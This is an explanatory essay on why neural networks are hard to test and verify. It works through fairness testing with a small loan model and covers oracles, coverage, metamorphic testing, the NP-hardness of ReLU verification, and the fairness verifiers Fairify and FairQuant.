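# Why neural networks resist conventional software testing, and how fairness testing responds

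## How software is tested, and what a neural network changes

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the results are right. Fairness testing, a branch of it, looks for decisions that change with a person's sex, race or age when they should not, such as a loan program rejecting a woman when it would have approved a man with the same finances. Most standard testing methods were developed for programs whose rules a person had written, so a tester could read the rules, count them and follow them one at a time. A neural network also has rules, in the sense that it reliably turns inputs into outputs, but they come from training and take the form of numbers that people cannot readily interpret.

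### Testing a written rule

Suppose a lender has the following policy, with income and debt both on a scale from 0 to 1. Approve the loan if income minus debt is above 0.3, but count only half of the debt if income is 0.8 or more. A programmer turns this into code and makes a slip:

```
1  def approve(income, debt):
2      counted = debt
3      if income >= 0.8:
4          counted = debt * 2
5      return income - counted > 0.3
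```

Line 4 doubles the debt when it should halve it. A tester who doesn't know this yet will try some test cases, each consisting of an input and its expected output. An applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.2 has 0.4 left over, so the expected output under the policy is approval. The program also approves the loan, so the test passes.

The tester could say "passes" only because the policy gave the right answer. A *test oracle* is whatever the tester uses to determine whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. A written specification is the most convenient kind of oracle. Some oracles need no specification, since a crash is a fault in almost any program. Where there is no specification and nothing crashes, a person has to judge each output, which is slow and costly. Of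 the 694 publications on oracles and related topics from 1978 to 2012 in the survey, 317 dealt with formal specifications and 56 with what to do when no automatic oracle exists.

The test above also never ran line 4. *Code coverage*, the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests executes, measures this sort of gap. The test ran lines 2, 3 and 5, three of the four statements in the body, so statement coverage is 75%. Its one applicant made the `if` condition false, so only one of the two branches ran and branch coverage is 50%. Coverage matters because, as The Fuzzing Book's *Code Coverage* explains, tests cannot reveal an error in a statement that none of them runs. Coverage tools print the program with the unexecuted lines marked, so here the tester would see that line 4 needs a test with a high-income applicant.

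Suppose the tester now tries income 0.9 and debt 0.1, so that every line and both branches have run. The program counts the debt as 0.2 where the policy counts it as 0.05, but the loan is approved either way, so coverage reaches 100% without exposing the bug. An applicant with income 0.9 and debt 0.4 would expose it. Under the policy, the debt counts as 0.2 and the loan is approved, but the program counts it as 0.8, finds only 0.1 left and refuses. Full coverage is therefore a fairly weak minimum standard. Lecture slides from Saarland University quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can show the presence of errors and never their absence.

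What happens after a failed test matters just as much for the comparison with neural networks. Ko's *Debugging* distinguishes three things that programmers tend to call "the bug". The *defect* is the faulty code (line 4), the *fault* is the wrong internal state it produces (a counted debt of 0.8), and the *failure* is the wrong behavior that somebody notices (the refusal). To debug the program, a programmer traces this chain backwards. The refusal came from line 5, which used `counted`. Line 4 was the last to set `counted`, and it multiplies where the policy divides. Ko notes that this search is guaranteed to reach the defect if the programmer checks everything upstream.

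Repairing a bug also depends on reading the code. Ko cites a study of bug fixes in open-source operating systems in which 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never read the source files they changed. There is no matching figure for the correct fixes, so this is suggestive at best. In the loan program, the repair is one character, and the programmer knows it is the right one because line 4 doesn't match the policy.

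### How a network computes

Some tasks are hard to program this way. Most people would describe a handwritten 9 as a loop with a stroke at the lower right, but making that description precise enough for a computer leads to endless exceptions. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, presents a 74-line program that identifies over 96% of digits correctly. The program learns from examples how to distinguish the digits, so the programmer doesn't have to define a loop.

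The basic unit of such a program is the *neuron*, which is a small formula. It multiplies each input by a number called a *weight*, adds the results together with one more number called the *bias*, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

output = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b)

A large weight means the input counts for a lot, and a negative weight means it counts against. The most popular choice of f is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, a stack of neurons would be equivalent to one weighted sum, however many layers it had. A neuron's output for a given input is its *activation*. A network consists of layers of neurons, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs.

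*Training* means finding good values for the weights and biases. The programmer collects examples with known answers and defines a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. A *gradient* is the direction and rate at which one quantity changes as others change. In training, it gives the change in the loss for a small change in each weight. The training program repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

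Boston University's *Neural Networks I*, a set of lecture notes, works through one training step by hand on about the smallest network possible, with two weights and two biases. For an input of 1, the right answer is 0 but the network outputs −2, giving a loss of 2. The gradient for the first weight is 4, so a small increase in this weight would raise the loss by about four times as much. The step therefore lowers the weight from 1 to 0.8 and adjusts the other three numbers by similar reasoning. The output is then −0.935 and the loss 0.437. Real training repeats such steps many times over many examples. The value 0.8 comes from this arithmetic, and nobody chose it to express a policy.

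Testers also use gradients. *DeepXplore*, a paper on a tool for testing deep networks, explains that training holds the input fixed and varies the weights, whereas a tester can hold the weights fixed and measure how the output would change if the input changed. From here on, "gradient" means how the output changes with the input.

### A two-neuron loan model

Here is a network small enough to compute on paper. It decides on loans from an income x1 and a debt x2, both between 0 and 1, and a group g, which is 0 or 1 and stands for something like sex. Call it the example network:

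```
h1    = max(0, 2·x1 − x2 − 0.4·g)
h2    = max(0, x2 − x1 + 0.3·g)
score = h1 − h2 − 0.5
```

It approves the loan if the score is above 0. The first neuron responds roughly to ability to pay and the second to debt in excess of income. Take an applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4, and run the network once for each group:

| | g = 0 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | max(0, 1.2 − 0.4 − 0) = 0.8 | max(0, 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 0.4 |
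| h2 | max(0, 0.4 − 0.6 + 0) = 0 | max(0, 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.1 |
| score | 0.8 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.2 |
| decision | approved | refused |

Two people with identical finances get different answers, and the only difference between them is the group.

Now try to debug it the way one would debug the loan program. Programmers don't write out a network's neurons one by one as above. They write general code that works for any network and keep the weights in a separate file:

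```
1  def approve(x, W, b, v, c):
2      h = maximum(0, W @ x + b)
3      score = v @ h + c
4      return score > 0
```

(The `@` sign multiplies and adds up whole lists of numbers at once.) Every line of this code is correct. No line refers to groups, and every applicant runs the same lines, so testing a single applicant gives 100% coverage. The same thing happens with full-size systems. *DeepXplore* found that one randomly picked input executed all of the code in most of the systems it tested, so it proposed counting active neurons instead of lines ("neuron coverage").

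Tracing the refusal backwards leads from the code to the weights, two of which multiply g (−0.4 in the first neuron and 0.3 in the second). Setting the −0.4 to zero raises this applicant's score for g = 1 to 0.2, which reverses the refusal. But with that change, somebody with income 0.6 and debt 0.6 still scores 0.1 in group 0 and −0.2 in group 1. The rule "group 1 needs better finances" is spread across both weights rather than written in a line of code.

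For the applicant at g = 0, the second neuron is off, so the gradient shows the score changing at a rate of 2 with income, −1 with debt and −0.4 with group. Extrapolating from the rate for group predicts a score of −0.1 at g = 1, but the true score is −0.2 because the second neuron switches on between g = 0 and g = 1. The error is small with two neurons, but in a large network a great many neurons may switch on or off between two inputs.

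Anyone can look at the two weights on g in the example network and see that both push the score down. *Interpretability* is the degree to which people can say what a model's internal parts represent and how they produce its outputs, and here it is close to complete. But networks in actual use have thousands of neurons and millions of weights, or far more, and their neurons do not come with descriptions like "ability to pay".

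### Checking outputs when nobody knows the right answer

Testing the network on the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 is also difficult because nobody has specified the correct decision. The loan program came with a policy that defined the correct decisions, whereas the network has only weights fitted to past examples. A lender that could write down the right decision for every applicant would have little need for the network.

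Programmers meet the same problem in ordinary software. Few people could say offhand whether −0.5365 is a correct answer for sin(12). But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct value of either. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, use this as their standard illustration of a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how outputs should relate when an input changes in a known way. The original input is called the source test case, and the altered one is the follow-up. The relation need not be an equality. For example, a search engine should not return more results after the user adds a keyword to a query.

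Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) to help testers learn more from tests that pass. One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list. A single wrong character makes it skip two places where it should skip one. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly returns position 6 for 25, but follow-up searches for the two neighbors, 18 and 40, both expose the error.

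Fairness provides a relation of this kind, because the decision should stay the same when only the group changes. According to *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025), researchers have used such relations as oracles for software that handles text, images and speech. The example network fails this fairness check on its first applicant.

However, a metamorphic relation is only a partial oracle, because a faulty program can still satisfy it. A sine program that always returned 0 would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x, and a network that refused every loan would never treat two groups differently.

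### What counts as unfair

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not change the decision. Which characteristics qualify is a legal and ethical question, and the tester takes the list as given. Two inputs that differ only in protected attributes and receive different decisions form a *discriminatory pair*. Papers often call each member of the pair an "individual discriminatory instance", as *MAFT* (2024) does in its formal definition. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether somebody earns over $50,000 a year, where changing only the age, from 23 to 33, flips the prediction. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes a three-layer network whose input has two attributes, the first protected, and which gives different outputs for [0, 5] and [6, 5].

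Because the definition allows only g to change, a test based on it would miss a network that infers a person's group indirectly, say from a postcode. One response is *counterfactual fairness*, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes as requiring the same prediction in a world where the person's attribute had been different. The postcode might also have been different in that world, so this test needs a theory of what causes what.

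*Group fairness* compares groups rather than individuals, and requires some rate, such as the approval rate, to be equal between them. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the usual versions. For loans, *independence* requires equal approval rates across groups. *Separation* requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, and likewise among people who would not. *Sufficiency* requires that people who received the same decision repay equally often in each group.

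Neither individual nor group fairness implies the other. Suppose the example network processes four applicants. In group 0, it approves one with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 and refuses one with income 0.3 and debt 0.5. In group 1, it approves one with income 0.9 and debt 0.2 and refuses one with income 0.6 and debt 0.4. Each group has an approval rate of one half, so independence holds exactly, but the two applicants with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 form a discriminatory pair. Conversely, a model that ignored g could have no discriminatory pairs and would still approve one group less often if that group had lower incomes. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* treats this as a real tension, since forcing the rates to match often means treating similar people differently. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) instead regards the two as complementary, one concerned with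 attributes that should be irrelevant and the other with attributes that should count.

### What the tester can see, and what a test can settle

In ordinary software, black-box tests come from the specification and white-box tests from the code, according to The Fuzzing Book. For neural networks, the distinction is mostly about what the tester can access. A *black-box test* uses only a model's inputs and outputs, which for the applicant above are in the bottom row of the table. A *white-box test* also uses the weights, gradients or activations, meaning everything above that row.

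*FairQuant* (2024) distinguishes a model that is fair for one given input from one that is fair for its whole input domain. A single discriminatory pair disproves fairness over the whole domain, but passing tests cannot prove it, because an input such as income can take any value between 0 and 1 and nobody can try them all. Establishing it requires *verification*, which means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated range.

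A neural network may be hard to test for reasons that would remain even if people could read it as they can read the loan program. The example network contains only nine nonzero numbers, all of them visible, yet the lender cannot learn from them who deserves a loan or which weight is wrong.

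## The conceptual argument: which assumptions of testing fail, and why

Researchers usually explain why networks are hard to test by pointing to where their rules come from. Pei, Wang and colleagues give the clearest version of this argument in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*. In ordinary software, they argue, developers write the decision logic themselves, as program statements. In a deep neural network, the logic is learned from a large dataset and stored in millions of weights. *DeepXplore* explains that developers can influence this logic only indirectly, by changing the training data, the input features or the layout of the network. Since any input runs all of the code, as in the example network, knowing which lines ran doesn't tell a tester which learned rules the test exercised.

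*DeepXplore* illustrates the consequence with two hidden faults. The first is in an ordinary program that misbehaves only when its input equals one particular number. Random tests will almost never hit that number, but a coverage tool would mark the faulty branch as unexecuted. The second is in an image classifier that mistakes a face for a car when one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to redness are both strongly active. Few photographs contain a red nose, so ordinary test images miss this fault too, and the tester has no unexecuted line to investigate. The classifier is hypothetical, and the example assumes that single neurons represent things people can name.

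Later authors made the same argument. Sekhon and Fleming (2019) write in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* that a network's code holds no information about its decision-making, and conclude that traditional methods cannot apply without transparent logic. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) add in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that in machine learning a fault can originate in the training data as well as in the code.

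I think this runs two facts together: a network's rules are outside its code, and they are hard to read.

Code coverage fails when a program's rules are outside its code, even if people can read those rules. A payroll program that looks up tax rates in a spreadsheet may run the same lines for every employee, so full coverage can miss a wrong rate. But an accountant can check the spreadsheet against the tax law. A neural network's rules are in its weights, which its owner can't read like a spreadsheet, and there is usually no equivalent of the tax law to check them against.

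*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) lists the lack of specifications and the lack of interpretability as separate problems. Separating them further gives four obstacles. A network comes without a specification, it has no meaningful units for a coverage tool to count, its repairs do not stay in one place, and its possible inputs far outnumber any set of tests. Two other systems help to show how much of this comes from opacity. One is a linear model, which anyone can read:

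```
score = x1 − 0.5·x2 − 0.2·g − 0.3
```

It uses the same income, debt and group as the example network and also approves the loan if the score is above 0. The other is the faulty loan program compiled into machine instructions that hardly anyone can read.

### No specification

Interpretability does not supply a missing oracle, and a tester who has an oracle can find bugs without it. The linear model gives an applicant in group 0 with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 a score of 0.1, and so approves the loan. If the weight on debt were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the score would be −0.02 and the model would refuse the loan. A reader can see that the weight is 0.5 but can't tell from this whether it is right. The tester can't read the compiled program, but the policy grants a loan at income 0.9 and debt 0.4, so when the program refuses one, the tester has found a bug.

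Pei and colleagues do not clearly separate a network's opacity from the difficulty of specifying what it should do. They justify testing only partial properties by saying that a network's logic is often opaque even to its designers. But their example is that completely specifying a self-driving car would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver, which would be just as hard if the network were transparent.

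Elaine Weyuker described the underlying problem in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the correct output is possible in principle but too difficult in practice. These include programs that people write to find an unknown answer, even if the program is only a page of readable mathematics. One remedy is a *pseudo-oracle*, a second program written independently for the same task, so that any disagreement reveals an error in at least one of them. *DeepXplore* does this with several networks trained for the same job. Sekhon and Fleming observed that the method passes wrong answers when all the networks agree on them, and flags some correct answers as errors.

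Sin(12) has a definite value, even if it is hard to compute, but many of the tasks people give to networks have no agreed definition of a correct answer. Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, considers this the main problem. According to his textbook, *Machine Learning in Production*, developers use machine learning because they cannot write the specification. This changes what a wrong answer means. A function that computes the next day's date has a bug if it is wrong for one date, but developers expect a cancer model to be wrong about some patients and ask whether it is accurate enough to be useful. Kästner therefore recommends speaking of a model's "fit" and avoiding the term "model bug".

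Marijan and Gotlieb instead attribute the missing oracle to non-determinism, meaning that a learned system can return different outputs for the same input. Kästner rejects this explanation in his book because most models are deterministic once trained, and repeating a wrong prediction doesn't help anyone find the right one. Kästner's argument is stronger, since the example network returns exactly −0.2 for the refused applicant every time and the lender still has no oracle. Randomness does complicate testing for language models that sample their words, but a tester can repeat the test, provided there is some way to tell good answers from bad.

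In practice, past examples serve as the specification. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) warns that the data do not always represent the problem correctly. A lender's records show which borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If the training examples are past decisions by loan officers who treated group 1 unfairly, a network that copies the officers will score well.

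Fairness testers are in a somewhat better position because they can state part of the specification. One rule is that the group should not matter, and Kästner's book suggests another, that a higher income should never reduce a credit limit. Reading the model can help check such rules for every applicant without running tests. The linear model subtracts 0.2 from the score for group 1, so anyone in group 0 with a score above 0 and up to 0.2 would lose the loan in group 1. In the example network, more income can only raise h1 and lower h2, so it never lowers the score.

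Interpretability would also help people judge whether the learned rules suit their purpose. Kästner's book compares training to requirements engineering, the work of finding out what users need before anyone writes code. People who couldn't have written a good requirement can often recognize a bad one, but only if they can read it. *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) says that the field still needs a systematic process for requirements engineering.

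### No meaningful units

Coverage requires units that run for some inputs and not for others, and that do distinguishable parts of the program's work. The units don't strictly have to be readable, since a tool can measure coverage on a compiled program by recording which machine instructions a test executes.

Networks meet this condition poorly. *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, Boiten's article for the British computing society BCS, argues that no meaningful notion of coverage exists because the entire system takes part in every computation. That's a little too strong, since a ReLU neuron at zero passes nothing on, and neuron coverage relies on the difference between active and inactive neurons. But neuron coverage may be of little use. In the example network, the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 in group 1 activates both neurons, so one test brings coverage to 100% before the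 tester has seen the approval in group 0 that makes the refusal suspicious. Sekhon and Fleming point out that combinations of neurons matter too, because each neuron adds up the values of many neurons in the layer before. A hundred neurons that can each be on or off allow up to 2^100 combinations, about 10^30.

Interpretability would help most here. If people could say what the parts of a network represent, they could list its learned rules and check which ones their tests had exercised. Those parts might not be neurons. Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)* holds that a hidden unit, a neuron between the input and the output, cannot on its own represent anything people would understand. Researchers have to look inside a given network to find out whether that is true of it. Even if the parts are readable, exercising all of them may not be enough. A single applicant in group 1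 with some income and some debt exercises every weight in the linear model, but one test is clearly too few.

### Repairs that do not stay local

Correcting line 4 of the loan program can change the answer only for applicants with an income of 0.8 or more, whereas retraining a network may change every weight, and so any answer. Boiten concludes that new errors are likely and that regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change, is impossible. A tester can still rerun old inputs on a retrained network, but can no longer reason that some behavior must be the same because the code behind it is the same.

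A readable model can have this problem too. Suppose the lender raises the weight on debt in the linear model from 0.5 to 0.8 to refuse the applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4. This changes the score of everyone with debt, and an applicant in group 0 with income 0.8 and debt 0.7 drops from 0.15 to −0.06 and also loses the loan. But because the model is readable, the lender can work out in advance who will be affected. Likewise, somebody who can read the example network can set both weights on g to zero, which removes every discriminatory pair and leaves group 0 unchanged.

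### Too many inputs

Pei and colleagues consider an image of a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels. Even if each pixel may change by at most one level of brightness, they calculate that there are as many as 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. Ordinary programs have fewer possible inputs, but still too many to test them all. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2^128 possible inputs.

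Testers of ordinary programs can group inputs and try only a few from each group. For the next-date function, Kästner's book suggests one group for days 1 to 27, separate groups for 28, 29, 30 and 31, and a division between leap years and other years. Within the first group, it hardly matters whether the tester tries the 3rd or the 15th. These groups come from the specification, so testers can use them on a compiled program too. With a network, inputs that look equivalent to a person may not be. *DeepXplore* found a self-driving network that correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of it.

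Interpretability would help here if it showed which inputs a network treats alike. Verification could also help without requiring anyone to understand the weights, although hardness theorems limit what it can prove efficiently.

### Whether the trouble is missing parts

Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University who spent 20 years on formal methods, traces most of these obstacles to neural networks' lack of *compositionality*, the property that lets engineers understand a system from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Compositionality also lets them build, check and reuse parts separately. Each neuron follows a precise formula, but the formulas and connections explain little of the network's overall behavior. The network therefore has no components to unit test, and Boiten calls testing the whole system "a drop in the ocean". Boiten concludes that using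 such systems in serious applications is irresponsible.

A system for captioning photographs is a useful test of this view because it does have components. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) takes the example from a 2017 paper by Nushi and colleagues. One model detects objects, a second writes 500 candidate sentences about them, and a third ranks the sentences and picks one. For one photograph the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that wasn't there. The language model had written an odd sentence, and the ranker had chosen it despite the low confidence. The error could be attributed to any of the three. For another photograph, the caption put a teddy bear on top of a computer that wasn't in the picture. When the researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, the caption got worse,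 adding a person who wasn't there.

Kästner and colleagues contrast this with tax software, where each component's output is right or wrong for the input it received. Correcting one component of such software can expose other bugs but cannot create them. They attribute the difference to specifications, which the captioning models lack. Two captions from one system show that such failures happen, but not how often. The captions are still evidence against the idea that dividing a network into parts would be enough, since somebody would still have to specify what each part should do.

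Not everyone agrees that networks lack compositional structure. In a talk announced by the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière proposed that language models combine vector representations in a structured way, so that compositional operations can explain their behavior. If he is right, Boiten has described the current state of understanding rather than a permanent property of networks. In a separate debate, "compositionality" means the ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements, as people do when they understand a sentence they have never heard. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reviews networks that reproduce such behavior, while *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), by Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, argues that networks still lack the systematic form of this ability that humans have. Even a network with this ability might have no parts that a tester could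 check separately.

### Large programs that nobody understands either

Conventional software is often less orderly than the comparison suggests. *Specification Engineering*, a report on a seminar of software researchers, calls writing good specifications a longstanding problem. Kästner and colleagues admit that most specifications in practice are informal or unwritten, and that parts which work alone can fail together. In one example, a blog plugin replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and another turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it breaks the weather tag by replacing its last two characters. The number of interactions grows exponentially with the number of plugins, so no developer can think through them all. Boiten also concedes that software engineering has had limited success with properties that belong to no single component, such as security and resource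 usage.

*A Whitebox Solution for Blackbox-Like Behaviors*, a commentary on DeepXplore, accepts that most complex software is practically impossible to reason about in full. But it argues that engineers can prove things about the critical components and test them extensively, while almost nothing equivalent exists for networks. The claim about networks is now dated, since Pei and colleagues went on to build verifiers for them. The claim about conventional software still marks a real difference. Kästner and colleagues note that engineers can in principle write a specification for a conventional component when they need one, and use it to decide which component is at fault. Engineers would not know what specification to write for a captioning model.

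### The network that followed the grass

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, was teaching a neural network to steer a Humvee using camera images of the road. The network learned from a few minutes of Pomerleau's own driving. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) recounts that the system seemed to work until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to judge the direction of the road, and there was no grass on the bridge.

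The network was tiny by later standards. A version that Pomerleau described in print around that time had 960 inputs, five neurons in the middle and 30 outputs, connected by 4,950 weights. Even so, according to the article, he found the fault by extensively testing how the network responded to different images, not by reading the weights. Pomerleau and Touretzky (1993) did study the network's internal features in *Analysis of Feature Detectors Learned by a Neural Network Autonomous Driving System*, but the article credits the discovery to the tests.

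The swerve was clearly wrong, even without a specification, but it was hard to explain and hard to foresee before the vehicle reached the bridge. Anyone who could have read "steer by the grass" in the weights would have objected immediately, without needing a complete account of good driving. Testing the network on pictures of bridges could also have exposed the problem, without anyone reading the weights. The case shows that a network can drive well on familiar roads by following a rule its developer never intended, and that a black-box test can uncover that rule. Because it is a single incident, retold by a journalist 25 years later, it doesn't show how common such rules are or whether inspecting the five neurons would have been quicker.

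## What can be proved about a network

Pomerleau's tests exposed the grass rule, but no number of test images could have shown that the network had no other rule like it. Verification could rule out such faults, at least for a property that we can state exactly. Individual fairness is such a property because it means there are no discriminatory pairs.

### Splitting the network into cases

For any given input, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. Once a verifier fixes which neurons are on, the max functions disappear and the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum, which can be analyzed with ordinary algebra. Checking every case can take a lot of computation because each neuron can double the number of on/off patterns. A network with n neurons has up to 2^n patterns, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons.

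To look for discriminatory pairs in the example network, a verifier makes two copies of it and gives both the same income and debt, but sets g to 0 in one and 1 in the other. It then checks whether one copy can approve while the other refuses. The two copies have four neurons in total, so there are 16 patterns of neurons being on or off, but most of these cannot occur. For instance, the first neuron can't be on for group 1 and off for group 0, because being in group 1 only lowers its sum. Seven patterns remain, one of which fits only an applicant with no income and no debt.

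In four of the seven, the first neuron is off for group 1. That requires 2·x1 − x2 to be at most 0.4, which leaves both scores below zero, so both copies refuse. The discriminatory pairs must be in the other three. Take the pattern in which the second neuron is off for group 0 and on for group 1, which happens when x2 is between x1 − 0.3 and x1. The scores are then:

```
group 0:  (2·x1 − x2) − 0.5
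group 1:  (2·x1 − x2 − 0.4) − (x2 − x1 + 0.3) − 0.5  =  3·x1 − 2·x2 − 1.2
```

The decisions differ when the first score is above 0 and the second is not, which means 2·x1 − x2 is above 0.5 and 3·x1 − 2·x2 is at most 1.2. The applicant with income 0.6 and debt 0.4 meets both conditions, with values of 0.8 and 1.0. The inequalities also cover every other applicant in this range whose decisions differ, including those nobody has tested.

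The other two patterns work the same way. Where debt exceeds income, everyone the network approves in group 0 would lose the loan in group 1. Where debt is at most x1 − 0.3, the same is true of anyone whose 2·x1 − x2 is above 0.5 and at most 0.9. The three regions together make up about 22% of all combinations of income and debt. The verifier has proved that the group makes no difference for the other 78%.

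### Why the general problem is hard

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is *NP-complete* to decide whether any input in a given range leads a ReLU network to an output in a given range. Problems in NP have solutions that are quick to check, and here running the network once checks a proposed input. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for every problem in NP. No one knows whether such a method exists, which is the P versus NP question.

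Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions of the form "at least one of these three statements is true", and the task is to find out whether all of them can hold at once. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One neuron then handles one condition:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

Each condition's y value is 1 if any of its three statements is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the y values. With n conditions, the total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution. A few more neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Anyone who could quickly verify what such networks can output could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

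Every neuron in this network has a plain meaning, so a person could read all of it, but that doesn't make it any easier to verify. The difficulty in the theorem therefore comes from the number of combinations, not from opacity.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) later corrected the proof's handling of inputs between 0 and 1 and showed that the result holds even for networks with one layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, the same shape as the example network.

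The hardness extends to fairness, because finding a discriminatory pair is at least as hard as deciding whether a network's output is ever positive. Given any network f and a number M larger than any output it can produce, we can add a neuron that computes max(0, f(x) − M·(1 − g)), where g is the protected attribute. The neuron outputs 0 when g = 0, and when g = 1 it is positive wherever f is. A discriminatory pair therefore exists exactly when f is positive somewhere.

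NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, from a prototype system for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding. After the method had split on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds it had derived often settled the rest. One property they checked was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The method proved this for 41 of the networks and ran out of time on the other four. Together, the 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 2^300.

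*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that exact verification can stay hard even after a little random noise is added to the weights, so the hard cases are not just unusual arrangements of weights. Even so, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that practical verifiers have become much more scalable in recent years.

Some stronger claims about hardness now need rechecking. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concluded that brute-force enumeration is essentially the best possible method as the number of inputs grows. Such bounds commonly assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported, so any bound that relied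 on it has lost its support. The theorem of Katz and colleagues still holds, because NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis. A faster method for 3-SAT also does not automatically give a faster verifier, because rewriting a network as a 3-SAT problem can make the problem much larger.

### Verifiers built for fairness

The obvious approach is to give the two copies to a general-purpose solver. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) reports a test of this on 25 networks that predict income, credit risk or the response to a bank's marketing. The solver settled only one of them within a limit of 30 hours. The paper's own tool first divides the range of inputs into boxes, then, for each box, deletes the neurons that stay off throughout it. In the example network, one such box covers incomes of at least 0.8 and debts of at most 0.5. The second neuron's sum there is at most 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.3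 = 0, so the neuron is off for both groups and can be deleted. The lowest possible score in the box is then 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the network approves everybody in it.

The 25 networks had between 10 and 318 neurons. With 30 minutes for each, Fairify found violations in 19 and reached no verdict on the other six. It proved no network fair over its whole input domain. A second run on those six, with an hour each and smaller boxes, found violations in three. In one credit network, however, Fairify certified 199 of 201 individual boxes as fair and found violations in the other two.

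One violation in an income network involves two people aged 89 who work 59 hours a week and differ only in race. A verifier checks every combination of values the input ranges allow, including those that will hardly ever occur in use.

Instead of using a solver, *FairQuant* calculates the range of scores that each group can get within a box. If both ranges are above zero, or both below, the box is fair. If one is above and the other below, everyone in the box suffers discrimination. Otherwise the tool splits the box and tries again. The ranges are quick to compute but often too wide, because the calculation loses information about how neurons depend on one another. A range may therefore include zero even when no real applicant scores zero.

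The tool's creators ran it on the same 25 networks and on seven others, some of them much larger, that predict reoffending from a dataset called Compas. It found violations in all 32 and never reached the 30-minute limit. The share of inputs that it certified as fair ranged from 19% to 99.8%, as these four networks illustrate:

| Task | Input attributes | Hidden neurons | Time | Certified fair | Undecided |
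|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 20 | 124 | 1.2 seconds | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 300 | 71 seconds | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Income | 13 | 128 | 4 minutes | 19.1% | 80.9% |
| Reoffending | 6 | 10,000 | 101 seconds | 97.6% | 0% |

FairQuant decided every input for the largest network (the remaining 2.4% is provably unfair) but left most inputs undecided for one with 128 neurons, so size alone clearly doesn't determine the difficulty. The Compas networks have only six input attributes, which probably helped, though FairQuant also did well on the credit network, which has 20. FairQuant stops splitting at a preset depth, and it would decide more with a higher limit. The percentages count every combination of attributes equally, so 98% of combinations may not be 98% of applicants.

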